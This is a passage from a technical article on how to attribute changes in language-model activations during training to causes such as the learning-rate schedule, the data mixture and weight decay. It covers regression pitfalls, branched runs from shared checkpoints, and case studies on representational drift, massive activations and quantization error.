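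$$E(Y_t) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 (t-t^*)X_t,$$

where $t^*$ is the starting time and $X_t$ is 1 from then on. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the trend that existed already, $\beta_2$ is the sudden change in level, and $\beta_3$ is the change in slope. For a training run, one might read $\beta_2$ as the effect of the data and $\beta_3$ as the effect of the cooldown.

That reading depends on an assumption about how each driver acts, which the same source calls the impact model. Suppose the new data lower a statistic by a total of 4, spread evenly over the cooldown because the model takes time to learn from them, and the falling learning rate lowers it by another 2, in proportion to the fall. The statistic then drops by 6 in a straight line. Because there is no jump, the regression attributes the full 6 to the learning rate and none to the data.

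The effects of a change in the learning rate can also be delayed, because weight decay acts slowly and the weight norm can lag far behind the schedule.

The shape of a statistic's response to the learning rate also matters. *OpenCoder* (2024), a report on a family of open models for programming, describes a cooldown in which the learning rate fell exponentially from $3\times10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$. The rate roughly halves in the first fifth of this cooldown. By then, a statistic that follows the learning rate should complete about half of its change, while one that follows the logarithm of the rate should complete only a fifth. If a researcher assumes the wrong relationship, the regression will attribute part of the mismatch to the data.

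Even with the right assumptions, the estimates are less precise than you would expect from the number of checkpoints. If the checkpoints are evenly spaced and the learning rate falls linearly during a cooldown that covers the last tenth of them, about 27% of the variation in $R_t$ is independent of $D_t$. The standard error of $c$ is then nearly twice what it would be if only the learning rate had changed. Neighbouring checkpoints also share nearly all of their training, so their errors are correlated and they provide less information than the same number of independent observations.

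### Exposure, indirect effects and unrecorded changes

Drivers that never switch can also be confounded. While the learning rate is constant, the number of steps, the number of tokens and the sum of all learning rates applied so far rise in exact proportion, so a time trend in a regression combines their effects. Repetition of the training text may be confounded with them too. The OpenCoder model with 1.5 billion weights was trained on its text four times over to reach 2 trillion tokens, so a change in the second trillion could reflect longer training or repeated exposure to the same files.

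A driver can also act through another quantity. For example, the learning rate can alter the activations through weight decay, which changes the weight norm. If the regression controls for the weight norm, the coefficient on the learning rate measures only the part of its effect that bypasses the norm. If the whole effect passes through the norm, the coefficient will be near zero, even though lowering the learning rate caused the change.

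Other changes do not appear in the published recipe. *Daedalus-150M* (Koutsiaris, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how one run departed from its plan. The run trained a small model for ordinary processors on 59.9 billion tokens. An interruption forced a restart from a checkpoint for the last 8% of training. The optimizer's running averages were missing after the restart and took a few hundred steps to build up again. Training also began a fresh pass over the text instead of continuing from where it had stopped, so some documents were used twice and others never. The new pass used a copy of the text that was 0.42 billion tokens smaller.

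All of this happened during the cooldown, after the main learning rate had fallen from 0.02 to 0.0035. Someone who knew only the planned schedule could easily attribute a late change in the activations to the cooldown.

The mixture missed its target as well. Koutsiaris limited each source to four repetitions and reassigned any share a source could not fill to the other sources. The absolute differences between planned and actual shares added up to 10.42 percentage points, just over the limit of 10 set before training. The total had been 9.94 with the larger copy of the text. The largest reported deviation of any source is 0.24 points, which is hard to reconcile with these totals because ten sources at 0.24 points each would add up to only 2.4. A researcher estimating a mixture's effect needs a log of what the model read at each step, because the configuration file gives only the intended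 proportions.

### Comparing trained and untrained text

One run can still support causal estimates if something varies within it while the schedule stays common. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, use the fact that a model reads different batches at different times. They ask how much training on a batch improves the model's predictions on that same batch. Let $\bar Y_c(g)$ be the average log-likelihood at checkpoint $c$ of the text that the model trains on at step $g$, and let $\infty$ stand for held-out text that it never trains on. Their estimate is

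$$\big[\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big]-\big[\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big].$$

For example, the log-likelihood might rise from $-300$ to $-280$ on the batch and from $-305$ to $-293$ on the held-out text. The gains are 20 and 12, so the estimated effect of training on the batch is 8. Subtracting the held-out gain removes the effects of the learning-rate schedule and of everything the model learned from other text, because these affected both log-likelihoods.

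This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount had the model not trained on the batch, an assumption known as parallel trends. It also requires that a batch has no effect before the model trains on it. Comparing the two groups at a single checkpoint is simpler, but requires both to come from the same distribution. Parallel trends can hold even when the distributions differ, for instance when developers have removed duplicates from the training text but not from the held-out text.

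Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia and found that memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. It also depended on the learning rate and on when in training the text appeared. They measured log-likelihood, but the same subtraction works for any internal statistic a researcher can compute for each passage.

However, the method misses any effect that a new data mixture has on how the model processes all text. Such an effect also appears on the held-out passages, so the subtraction removes it along with the effect of the learning rate.

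### A long phase at a constant learning rate

Another approach is to study a phase in which one driver does not change. OpenCoder-1.5B trained at a constant learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ for almost all of its 2 trillion tokens, so a change in the rate cannot explain changes in the model during that phase. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, examined 35 checkpoints from this phase, between 4.19 billion and 2.03 trillion tokens, although the first comes from step 1,000, halfway through the 2,000-step warmup.

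Wilam examined whether the neurons that respond to a construct stay the same once the model has learned it. A construct is a named piece of the Python language, such as the `for` loop or the function `len`. A neuron here is one hidden unit in an MLP, and the model has 147,456 of them.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, explains how to measure the response. For each construct, a program writes 720 short prompts that contain it (set A) and 720 that contain the same word in another role, for instance inside a string or a comment (set B). It draws variable names, nesting and surrounding code at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files. The response of neuron $i$ is

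$$p_i = \frac{\bar x_i^{A} - \bar x_i^{B}}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the neuron's mean activation at the first token of the construct and $\sigma_i$ is its usual spread at that kind of position in ordinary code. Subtracting the mean over set B removes the response to the word alone. The 5% of neurons with the largest values, 7,373 in all, are the construct's carriers. The study covers 169 constructs, after excluding those for which the measurement often landed on the wrong token.

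To get a noise floor, the program writes the whole set of prompts twice, with different surrounding code. At a trained checkpoint, the two versions agree on about 84% of the carriers, so about 16% differ even though the model is the same. Wilam subtracts this 16% from the turnover, which is the share of carriers lost between two checkpoints. Both versions use the same eight basic snippets per construct, so the 16% reflects only the surrounding code and doesn't measure how much another training run would differ.

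Turnover slowed throughout training but never fell to the noise level. The figures below are medians over the constructs, with the noise already subtracted.

| Distance between checkpoints | Part of training | First reading | Last reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 4 to 84 billion tokens | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 20,000–30,000 steps | after 84 billion | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 50,000–100,000 steps | after 84 billion | 0.53 | 0.35 |

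For 16 of the constructs, Wilam could also measure the loss at positions where the grammar largely determines what comes next, such as the colon after `for x in y`. After 84 billion tokens this loss was flat in 20 of 24 series and rose in the other four. Meanwhile, the model depended more and more on the carriers of the moment. Removing them raised the loss by 0.06 nats more than removing an equally large random set at the first checkpoint, by 0.25 at 84 billion tokens and by 0.40 at the end. (A nat is the unit of loss when it uses natural logarithms.)

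The carriers at 84 billion tokens had largely lost their role by the end of training. Only 14% of them were still carriers, and removing the old set raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing a random set did, with an interval from $-0.01$ to 0.42. The activations therefore kept reorganising long after the measured behaviour had stopped improving, without any change in the learning rate.

### How checkpoint spacing can imitate a cause

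Wilam predicted that most constructs would settle, and the first analysis seemed to show that a few did. The planned rule counted a construct as settled once a later checkpoint kept more than 70% of its carriers and this remained true to the end. Twelve constructs met the rule, all at the same checkpoint, 1.527 trillion tokens into training.

The cause was the spacing of the checkpoints. The rule compared each checkpoint with a later partner that had seen between 1.25 and 2 times as many tokens. Near the end of training, only the closest of these partners exist, and close checkpoints have more carriers in common. The median share of carriers kept was 0.73 when the partner had seen 1.2 to 1.35 times as many tokens and 0.61 when it had seen 1.65 to 2.1 times as many. At the same checkpoint, one construct kept 0.717 of its carriers when compared with a near partner and 0.611 with a farther one,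 so whether it counted as settled depended on the choice of partner. A second version of the rule, which used partners a fixed number of steps away, produced 13 settling dates, all at the checkpoint whose partner was unusually close.

Under the corrected rule, a construct has settled only if both versions agree, an earlier checkpoint is below the threshold, and at least two later checkpoints stay above it. None of the 169 constructs met these conditions.

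The same error could make a cooldown look like a cause. Neighbouring OpenCoder checkpoints are up to 91,000 steps apart late in the constant phase, but only about 1,000 steps apart on average in the cooldown. Comparing neighbours would therefore show a sharp slowdown at the start of the cooldown even if the model kept changing at the same speed. Under the original rule, all 169 constructs appeared to settle at the first cooldown checkpoint.

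Dividing turnover by the number of steps between checkpoints does not fix this, because turnover does not grow in proportion to that number. At around 84 billion tokens, turnover was 0.19 over 1,000 steps and 0.40 over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. An early draft of the study used this division and described the speed of change as roughly constant. Wilam then tried fitting a curve that started from zero turnover at zero steps, but this also failed because results from two sets of prompts differ by 16% even at a single checkpoint. Comparing pairs of checkpoints the same number of steps apart, after subtracting the noise, showed that the change kept slowing.

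A remaining artefact affected the measured size of the response, not which neurons carried it. The response grew for 144 constructs when divided by each neuron's usual spread, but shrank for 148 without that division, because the spread had fallen faster than the response. A falling median can raise the ratio of the maximum to the median in the same way. Anyone looking for what strengthened the response would have been trying to explain an increase that had not occurred.

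### Could the study have missed a settling?

Finding no settled constructs means little if the method could not have detected one. Wilam tested whether it could by inserting artificial settlings into the measured turnover curves at five points between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Some were abrupt and others gradual, and each included noise taken from the curves of other constructs.

The corrected rule detected at least 99.1% of the abrupt settlings at every date. It detected at least 99.4% of the gradual ones placed at up to 500 billion tokens, but none of those placed at 1 or 1.5 trillion, because they were still under way at the last checkpoint. It reported no settling in 338 curves without an insertion.

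The result is therefore strong evidence that the set of carriers did not settle abruptly between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, or gradually before about 500 billion. It may still have settled slowly over the last three quarters of training. Wilam also finalized the settling rule after seeing the data, although the test of the rule's power came after that.

The same kind of test is useful for any claim that a driver had no effect on an internal statistic. Adding effects of known size to the real curves shows how large an effect must be for the method to detect it.

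### The cooldown and the change of data

OpenCoder's developers gave the model a cooldown of 100 billion tokens. *OpenCoder* places it after the full 2 trillion tokens, but in the checkpoints that Wilam used, it branches off the main run at 1.57 trillion. Over equal numbers of steps, the carriers changed more slowly on this branch for all 169 constructs. Wilam had predicted that the change would slow down if the learning rate sets its speed.

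The data mixture changed at the same time. About 84% of the cooldown text came from the original mixture, 12% was algorithmic code that the developers found by searching for phrases such as "leetcode" and "def solution", and the rest was synthetic. Since "def" begins a function definition in Python, the new mixture may well have contained more of the constructs the study measures.

There are reasons to suspect that the learning rate contributed to the slowdown. The average rate over the branch was about 28% of the peak, so under an optimizer like AdamW the weights could not move as far. New data would also be more likely to speed up a reorganisation than to slow it down. But these arguments come from general knowledge of optimizers, and they don't show how much of the slowdown the learning rate explains. The rate fell gradually during the branch, but the branch added only 6% to the model's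 earlier training, which is too little to use that fall to separate the effect of the rate from that of the new data. Wilam left the prediction undecided.

### Testing the predictions of candidate causes

When a regression cannot separate the causes, a researcher can work out what else each cause would produce and look for that in the same checkpoints. Wilam did this for five explanations of why the carriers keep changing.

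Free diffusion is the explanation with the clearest predictions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) analyses a linear network that has already learned its task. The noise in stochastic gradient descent, which comes from training on a random sample at each step, keeps moving the weights along directions that leave the loss unchanged. As a result, the network's internal response to an input drifts, more slowly for inputs that appear more often.

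If the same process drives the change in OpenCoder, common constructs should keep more of their carriers than rare ones. They can be compared within one run because constructs at the same checkpoint share the learning rate and the amount of training. Wilam recorded the prediction before looking at the checkpoints, and it failed. The median rank correlation between a construct's frequency and the share of carriers it kept was $-0.07$ across 19 early checkpoints and $-0.03$ in late ones. A pilot on 30 constructs had found a correlation of $+0.54$, but this did not replicate on the 162 constructs with a known frequency.

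Free diffusion also predicts a steady speed at a constant learning rate, but the change kept slowing. Under free diffusion, a weight that moves by $\eta$ in a random direction at every step travels about $\eta\sqrt{D}$ in $D$ steps. In the one layer that Wilam measured, weights travelled about 65% of this distance over 20,000 to 30,000 steps early in training and 30% late in training, as successive steps increasingly cancelled each other out.

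This is evidence against unconfined diffusion as the full explanation in OpenCoder. It does not contradict the original derivation, which covers two-layer linear networks under plain gradient descent. OpenCoder's training data is not public, so Wilam estimated the frequencies from public Python code. Errors in those estimates would weaken a real correlation but probably not hide a strong one.

There is weak support for the displacement explanation, in which a construct loses carriers because the model uses those neurons for other constructs it is learning. Constructs lost slightly more carriers when the carrier sets of all other constructs grew, with a rank correlation of 0.09. But neurons that carried many constructs changed the least, which is the opposite of what competition for neurons predicts.

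Branching is the hypothesis that a neuron's meaning gradually widens to related constructs while its response to the original one weakens. The initial evidence for it came from an imbalance in the prompts. Prompts for `for` loops, for example, often contain the word "range", while the matching prompts without a loop do not, so neurons that respond to "range" count as carriers of the loop. When a neuron left one construct's set, its response to constructs that shared a token with that construct rose 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as chance would predict. After Wilam excluded pairs with this imbalance, the figure fell below chance.

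The best-supported explanation is that many sets of neurons can do the same job, and training moves the model among them. This predicts that behaviour will stay stable while the neurons carrying it change, which the study found. It also predicts that neurons that leave a set should return. Of about 18 million departures, 57% ended in a return to the same set, compared with 17% for similar neurons that were outside the set at the same moment. Most departures were too large to be measurement noise. No complete set ever returned, which rules out switching between a few fixed arrangements. The model seems instead to use a changing sample from a large pool of suitable neurons for each construct.

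Wilam assembled the five explanations after seeing the results, so this good fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. Equivalent arrangements also explain why the carriers can change, but not what makes them change. The arrangements are a property of the network, and a researcher cannot set them separately, as one can set the learning rate or the mixture.

Weight decay is a driver of change, but the checkpoints provide little evidence about its effect. The OpenCoder release doesn't specify the optimizer or the strength of weight decay. At the training software's default setting, the pull towards zero would be a small part of each step. The norms of the three weight matrices in the measured layer grew by 81% to 89%, but this doesn't rule out weight decay, since weights below their balance point grow even with it. Wilam neither attributes the changes to weight decay nor rules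 it out.

None of the five accounts explains why the change slowed while the learning rate stayed the same. Weight growth may have contributed. If the steps keep their length while the weights nearly double in size, each step is a smaller fraction of the weights and should change the network's behaviour less. The model also had less left to learn as training went on, and both of these changes happened alongside everything else that accumulates over a run. Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same text, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. Branches from a shared checkpoint would allow a similar comparison with less compute.

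## Branching runs from a shared checkpoint

A branch is a training run that continues from a saved checkpoint with one or more drivers changed. Branches from one checkpoint share the same earlier training, so any difference between them arose afterwards. OpenCoder's cooldown was a branch, but its developers changed the learning rate and the data mixture together. Two more branches, each with only one of the changes, would have shown the effect of each change on its own.

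Branches also help when developers adjust a run in response to its results. According to *Gaperon* (2025), a report on three English and French models, the developers lowered the learning rate by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$ at a time and switched data mixtures when benchmark scores stopped improving. If the activations changed after such an adjustment, the new setting may have caused the change, or it may have been under way already. Continuing from the same checkpoint with the old settings would show which explanation is right.

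### The protocol

A branch needs a copy of everything that determines the next update. This includes the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the position in the training data. Many released checkpoints contain only the weights, so the running averages are missing.

Starting AdamW with empty averages changes the first updates. AdamW corrects for the missing history, so on the first step it divides each gradient by its absolute value and moves every weight by the full learning rate. In an ongoing run, much of the noise in the gradients cancels in the average. If a weight's gradients are pure noise and the average keeps 90% of its old value at each step, the typical move is only $\sqrt{0.1/1.9} \approx 0.23$ times the learning rate. For that weight, the first step after a reset is about four times the typical size.

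*Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that continued training a published Pythia-70M checkpoint for 20,000 steps on different text, with the optimizer's running averages reset. To isolate the effect of the text, the experiment would need a second continuation with the same reset but the original text.

All branches should train on the same batches in the same order. If the data mixture is the cause being tested, the batches must differ, but a researcher can keep the documents common to both mixtures in the same order and replace only the rest. Researchers should also measure every branch on the same text, fixed in advance.

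One branch continues with nothing changed. This control shows how the statistic would have moved anyway. If the original run continued past the checkpoint, the control should also closely match that run, and a gap between them means the restart itself changed something.

Each of the next branches changes one driver. For example, *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) kept the batch size, weight decay, optimizer settings and context length the same in its cooldown branches and added no new warmup. However, it started the cooldown for each of its eight configurations from that configuration's own checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so the configurations had trained for different lengths of time. This is reasonable for comparing their best results, but it mixes the effect of a configuration with the effect of more training.

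Under AdamW, lowering the learning rate in a branch also weakens weight decay. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) gives evidence that this coupling matters. The paper reports tests of finished models on their training text, in the original training order. The resulting loss curve kept its shape when the learning rate, weight decay or batch size changed, as long as a timescale set by all three stayed the same. The result concerns loss rather than internals, but a researcher who suspects that weight decay caused an internal change could run two cooldown branches, one with $\lambda$ fixed and one that raises $\lambda$ as the learning rate falls.

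The last branch changes both drivers. Suppose a statistic ends at 10 in the control, at 9 with new data and at 8 with a cooldown. If the effects simply add up, it should end at 7 with both changes. If it ends at 5, the drivers interact, and the branches with a single change could not have revealed this. (How to divide the extra fall of 2 between the drivers is a separate question.)

### Where to branch and how long to run

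A phase at a constant learning rate is a convenient place to branch. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a constant-rate run that the developers copied whenever they needed a finished model, cooling down only the copy. The main run continued unchanged, so it can serve as the control if both use the same data. Under a cosine schedule, the learning rate has already partly decayed by any later checkpoint, and a constant-rate branch has to hold whatever rate the schedule had reached.

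Branching later reduces chance differences. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small models on text as a sequence of bytes, branched them at four points, and gave each branch the remaining data in a different order. They then measured how much the branches' predictions disagreed, compared with models trained separately from the start. If $b$ is the branching point and $T$ the full length of training, the share of the disagreement that disappears is roughly

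$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

Branching halfway through removes about 63% of the disagreement that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured. Their measure behaves like a variance, so the typical difference falls to $\sqrt{0.37} \approx 61\%$ of its former size. In the earlier example, a statistic with a standard deviation of 5 across seeds differed by about 7 between two separate runs. That difference would fall to about 4.3 if activations followed the same law, but they may not, since Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured predictions.

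A late branch leaves the driver less time to act, and its result may apply only to models in that late state. Branches from one checkpoint also share everything that was accidental about the run up to that point. A statistic could respond to a cooldown in one run and hardly respond in another, and branches from the first run alone would not show this. A general claim about the recipe needs branches from at least two independently trained runs.

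How long a branch needs to run depends on how slowly the driver acts. At OLMo's peak learning rate, its weight decay shrinks a weight by 3% in 1,000 steps, so a branch of that length would probably miss most of the effect. Cooldowns also need enough time. *Puro-2B* (2026) reports that runs with a higher peak learning rate needed a longer cooldown to reach their best loss. In the first phase of LLM-jp-4's training, the cooldown took 100,000 steps for the standard model and 50,000 for the version that splits its MLPs into expert subnetworks. Measuring throughout the branch helps, because a difference still growing at the last step is only a lower limit on the eventual effect.

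### Repeats and cost

*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) shows why repeats matter. The experimenters fine-tuned a small model on either a narrow or a diverse set of texts, at either a high or a low learning rate, and examined its behaviour. The largest effect was a difference between the two sets at the low rate. But two runs on the narrow set that differed only in seed were just as far apart, so the experimenters reported the effect as an unreplicated observation.

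Branches take much less compute than full runs. If each branch lasts a tenth as long as the main run, and the main run serves as the control, the three other branches add 30% to the compute, compared with 300% for training three more models from the start. Running all four settings three times, with a separate control branch each time, takes 12 branches and 120% of the main run's compute.

The number of combinations doubles with each two-setting driver, so testing every combination of five drivers takes 32 branches. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) describes an experiment on five training ingredients that used only 16 of the 32 combinations, chosen so that each ingredient was present in half of them. The experiment ran each combination twice, and the core runs used about 9.6 billion tokens in total.

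Running only these 16 combinations makes some effects impossible to separate. The estimated effect of one ingredient also includes the joint effect of the other four, and the estimate for a pair includes the joint effect of the other three. The estimates are reliable only if these three-way and four-way effects are small. The outcome was validation loss, but the same plan would work for activations.

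### How massive activations develop

The clearest use of branching to study activations concerns massive activations, which can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones. They occur mostly at the first token of a text. Each attention head has to distribute a total weight of one over the tokens it can see, and when none is relevant, most of the weight goes to a token that carries little content, called an attention sink. Massive activations appear at that token, in a few fixed channels. They make it harder to run a model at low numerical precision, because a scale wide enough for the largest values leaves few steps for representing ordinary ones.

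Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked massive activations through the checkpoints of nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*. They divided the largest activation in each layer by the median and averaged the ratio over ten text samples, which gave a standard error of about 2%. At the end of training, the highest ratio was 83 in the smallest model and 3,200 in the largest.

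In most middle layers, the ratio kept rising to the end. In the first few and last few layers it usually peaked early and then fell. One formula with five parameters fits both patterns:

$$f(t) = A\,e^{-\kappa x}\ln x + K, \qquad x = \gamma t + t_0.$$

$A$ sets the height of the curve and $K$ its baseline, while $\gamma$ and $t_0$ stretch and shift time. $\kappa$ controls how fast the curve comes down. The derivative is zero at the peak, where $x\ln x = 1/\kappa$. The peak is at $x \approx 5.7$ when $\kappa = 0.1$, and the curve has no peak when $\kappa = 0$. The formula accounted for an average of 98.4% of the variation within a layer, across 188 layers.

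The close fit does not explain the peak, because Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues chose the formula for how well it matched the observed curves. They write $\lambda$ for the parameter called $\kappa$ here, but the parameter has no established connection to weight decay. They suggest that the peak may reflect two stages of learning, but within one run, the falling learning rate or the continuing weight decay could equally have produced it.

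### Switching weight decay off

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested this with branched runs. They trained a model with 51 million weights for 40,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, using AdamW, weight decay of 0.1 and a cosine schedule. The formula fitted the ratio in this model too. In one layer, the ratio rose to about 400 by the end of training. The largest activation in that layer peaked near step 20,000 and then declined, but the ratio kept rising because the median fell faster.

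The massive activations also appeared in different channels when the seed changed. Channel 207 was the largest in one run and channel 263 in another, and three seeds of Pythia-410M had no channel in common among their top three. Within a run, the largest channel stayed the same from about step 5,000. Comparing channel 207 across seeds is therefore meaningless, but branches that start after step 5,000 can be compared channel by channel.

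To test weight decay, McClendon and colleagues took a checkpoint near the peak and trained it for 8,000 more steps, once with weight decay and once without. They restored the optimizer's running averages, gave both branches the same batches, and held the learning rate at its checkpoint value. A third branch kept weight decay but let the learning rate fall on schedule. Every 100 steps, they measured the activations at the sink token on the same 24 text sequences.

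The median activation responded as follows:

| | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| With weight decay | fell by 11% | fell by 18% |
| Without weight decay | kept rising | no result stated |

The left column is strong evidence that weight decay caused the median to fall in this model. Its two branches had the same training history, data and learning rate, but the median moved in opposite directions. The top row suggests that the falling learning rate increased the decline by 7 percentage points when weight decay was on.

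The bottom right cell has no figure, so the table does not show whether a falling learning rate would lower the median on its own. The 18 points therefore can't be divided into 11 from weight decay and 7 from the schedule, because the schedule might have no effect without weight decay. The closest evidence is that the largest activation never peaked under the falling schedule when weight decay was off, but the largest activation and the median can behave differently. In the constant-rate branch with weight decay, the median fell while the largest activation levelled off.

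McClendon and colleagues did not vary the data mixture, and they report no repeated seeds for these branches. The opposite directions are unlikely to be noise, especially with a measurement every 100 steps, but the 7-point gap is less certain.

The branches were long enough for weight decay to affect the weights. If they started around step 20,000, the learning rate was about $3.3\times10^{-4}$, and weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights by 23% in 8,000 steps.

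### The balance behind the peak

McClendon and colleagues then varied the weight decay strength $\lambda$ under the cosine schedule, using values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Each doubling moved the peak of the largest activation earlier by roughly the same number of steps. The height of the peak was approximately proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so each doubling lowered it by about 29%.

They explain this as a balance between growth and weight decay. Let $w$ be the weights that write to the largest channel, and assume that the activation is proportional to their norm. If the outward push of the gradient steps weakens in proportion to $1/\|w\|$, then approximately

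$$\frac{d\|w\|^2}{dt} = 2\eta\,(c - \lambda\|w\|^2),$$

where $c$ is a constant. While the weights are small, the second term hardly matters, so the squared norm grows linearly and the norm as $\sqrt{t}$. Growth stops where $\|w\| = \sqrt{c/\lambda}$, which gives the observed $\lambda^{-1/2}$.

The assumption that the push weakens as $1/\|w\|$ came from the sweep, so the sweep's agreement with $\lambda^{-1/2}$ does not test the model. The growth before the peak is a better test, and the norm followed $\sqrt{t}$ there, as the model predicts. The fitted exponent ranged from $-0.51$ to $-0.57$ depending on the method, so the push may weaken somewhat more slowly than $1/\|w\|$. The sweep also had only four values of $\lambda$, and the learning rate was falling in every run, so earlier peaks occurred at higher learning rates.

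The balance derived earlier, for gradient steps at right angles to the weights, has the same form with $c = \eta\|u\|^2/2$, where $u$ is the preconditioned gradient step. Its balance point therefore depends on the learning rate. In the mechanism McClendon and colleagues propose, the steps point partly along the weights, and the balance point does not depend on the learning rate. They found some support for this in Pythia-410M, where the average preconditioned step pushed the weights behind the large channels outwards more strongly than weight decay pulled them in. Branches at several constant learning rates could help tell the two mechanisms apart.

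Neither version explains why the largest activation declined after its peak. With weight decay of 0.1, the norm of the weights behind that activation rose from 10.8 to 11.5 during the decline, but the activation per unit of norm fell from 4.2 to 3.2, so the activation dropped by about 19%. McClendon and colleagues say that they do not claim weight decay shrinks these weights, and that they have not established why the same weights came to produce less activation. The norm fell only with strong weight decay.

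The branches therefore show that weight decay is a cause of the falling median, but not how it lowers the median. Weight decay applies to many parts of the network, and McClendon and colleagues switched it off in all of them at once. Switching it off only for the embeddings, or only for the MLPs, could narrow down which parts are involved.

Another set of branches in the same study shows how the choice of comparison can mislead. After the researchers doubled the weights behind the largest channel, 200 to 300 further steps of training pulled the activation back towards its old size. A random channel with equally large weights responded less, which suggested that training regulates the massive activation in particular. But the random channel also had a much smaller activation. When the researchers scaled up the 16 largest channels together, raising the sink token's overall size by the same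 amount as before, training removed 71% of the excess, compared with 73% when they doubled the largest channel alone. The response seems to depend on the overall size of the activations at that token.

They also plotted each branch alongside its gap to the control. The gap can close because the control moves towards the altered branch, in which case training has not restored anything.

All the branches come from the 51-million-weight model. McClendon and colleagues also trained models of 203 and 380 million weights, and analysed Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion, but did not repeat the weight-decay test on them. In the small model the largest channels form a continuous range, whereas in fully trained Pythia models a few channels are far larger than the rest, so those models could respond differently to weight decay. The result makes weight decay a more plausible cause of the falling activation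 norms that Merrill saw in OLMo 7B, but doesn't show that it caused them, because that model is more than a hundred times larger than the one tested.

### Token count and quantization error

Researchers have also used cooldown branches to challenge an earlier attribution, though that one concerned damage from quantization rather than an activation. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and the rounding usually makes the model's predictions slightly worse. Two 2024 studies, by Kumar and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues, concluded that this damage grows as a model trains on more tokens. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that those studies did not adequately control for the learning-rate schedule.

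They measured the damage as the relative increase in loss,

$$\frac{\text{loss after quantization}}{\text{loss before quantization}} - 1,$$

so a rise from 2.50 to 2.60 counts as 4%. Their main method rounded the weights to 3 or 4 bits.

The study began with hundreds of public checkpoints from six model families. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the error rose quickly at first, stayed fairly level while the model trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, and then jumped in the cooldown. If the number of tokens were the main cause, the error should have kept rising during the constant phase. In OLMo 2, the error rose slowly during the cosine schedule and sharply during the short cooldown.

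These public runs are good evidence against a simple effect of token count, but they don't prove that the falling learning rate caused the jump. OLMo 2's developers also changed the data mixture for the cooldown, as many developers do. Other training changes can affect the error too. In SmolLM3's later stages, training on longer texts lowered the error, and a stage meant to teach reasoning raised it.

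The main evidence therefore comes from the controlled runs. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a model with 160 million weights on up to 100 billion tokens from a single corpus, FineWeb-Edu. They kept the learning rate constant in the main run and started cooldown branches from it at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens. Comparing a branch with the main run after similar amounts of training shows the effect of the cooldown. The effect of the token count can be seen by comparing the ends of the branches, since all of those models have had a cooldown.

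The error jumped in every branch and ended at a similar level, even though the longest run used several times as many tokens as the shortest. It rose only slightly on the main run. In this model, the cooldown therefore affected the error much more than the token count did. The corpus stayed the same throughout, so a new data mixture cannot explain the jump.

The length of the cooldowns is unclear. The paper gives it as both 1,900 steps and 10% of the run, but 1,900 steps is 1% of the full 190,000-step run.

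Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also repeated part of the study by Kumar and colleagues. When each token count had its own cosine schedule, the error grew with the number of tokens, as in the original study. With a constant learning rate and a cooldown, the error did not grow in the model with 160 million weights and grew more slowly in the one with 70 million. Token count may still matter, given the growth in the smaller model, but its effect depends on the schedule.

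In further runs, a higher peak learning rate reduced the quantization error, and stronger weight decay reduced it by a smaller amount. The weight-decay runs used a version of the optimizer that does not scale the decay by the learning rate. Training with Defazio's AdamC changed both the gradient norm and the weight norm but left the error almost the same, which is evidence that neither norm explains the jump by itself.

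Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues did not measure activations in any of these runs. A cooldown could make the loss more sensitive to rounding without changing the median or largest activation. They suspect something like this, because the curvature of the loss rose sharply whenever the learning rate fell. The experiment supports a claim only about quantization error, but its branches would work equally well for studying activations.

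### Averaging checkpoints instead of cooling down

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints from a constant-rate run gives a cheap imitation of a cooldown. Suppose that $\theta_0$ is a checkpoint and that training subtracts the updates $g_1, g_2, g_3$ to reach $\theta_1, \theta_2, \theta_3$. The average of the four checkpoints is

$$\frac{\theta_0+\theta_1+\theta_2+\theta_3}{4} = \theta_0 - \tfrac34 g_1 - \tfrac12 g_2 - \tfrac14 g_3.$$

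The average contains the first update at three quarters of its size and the last at one quarter, as if the learning rate had fallen in a straight line. *WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generalises this to schedules that multiply the updates by decreasing factors $a_1, \dots, a_k$, none greater than 1. The last checkpoint gets the weight $a_k$, each checkpoint $j$ between the first and the last gets $a_j - a_{j+1}$, and the first gets $1 - a_1$.

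The algebra is exact, but the comparison with a cooldown is approximate. In a real cooldown, the smaller updates take the model to different weights, where the gradients differ, while the averaged updates all come from the constant-rate run. Tian and colleagues also assume in their derivation that the updates are independent, and they ignore the optimizer's running averages.

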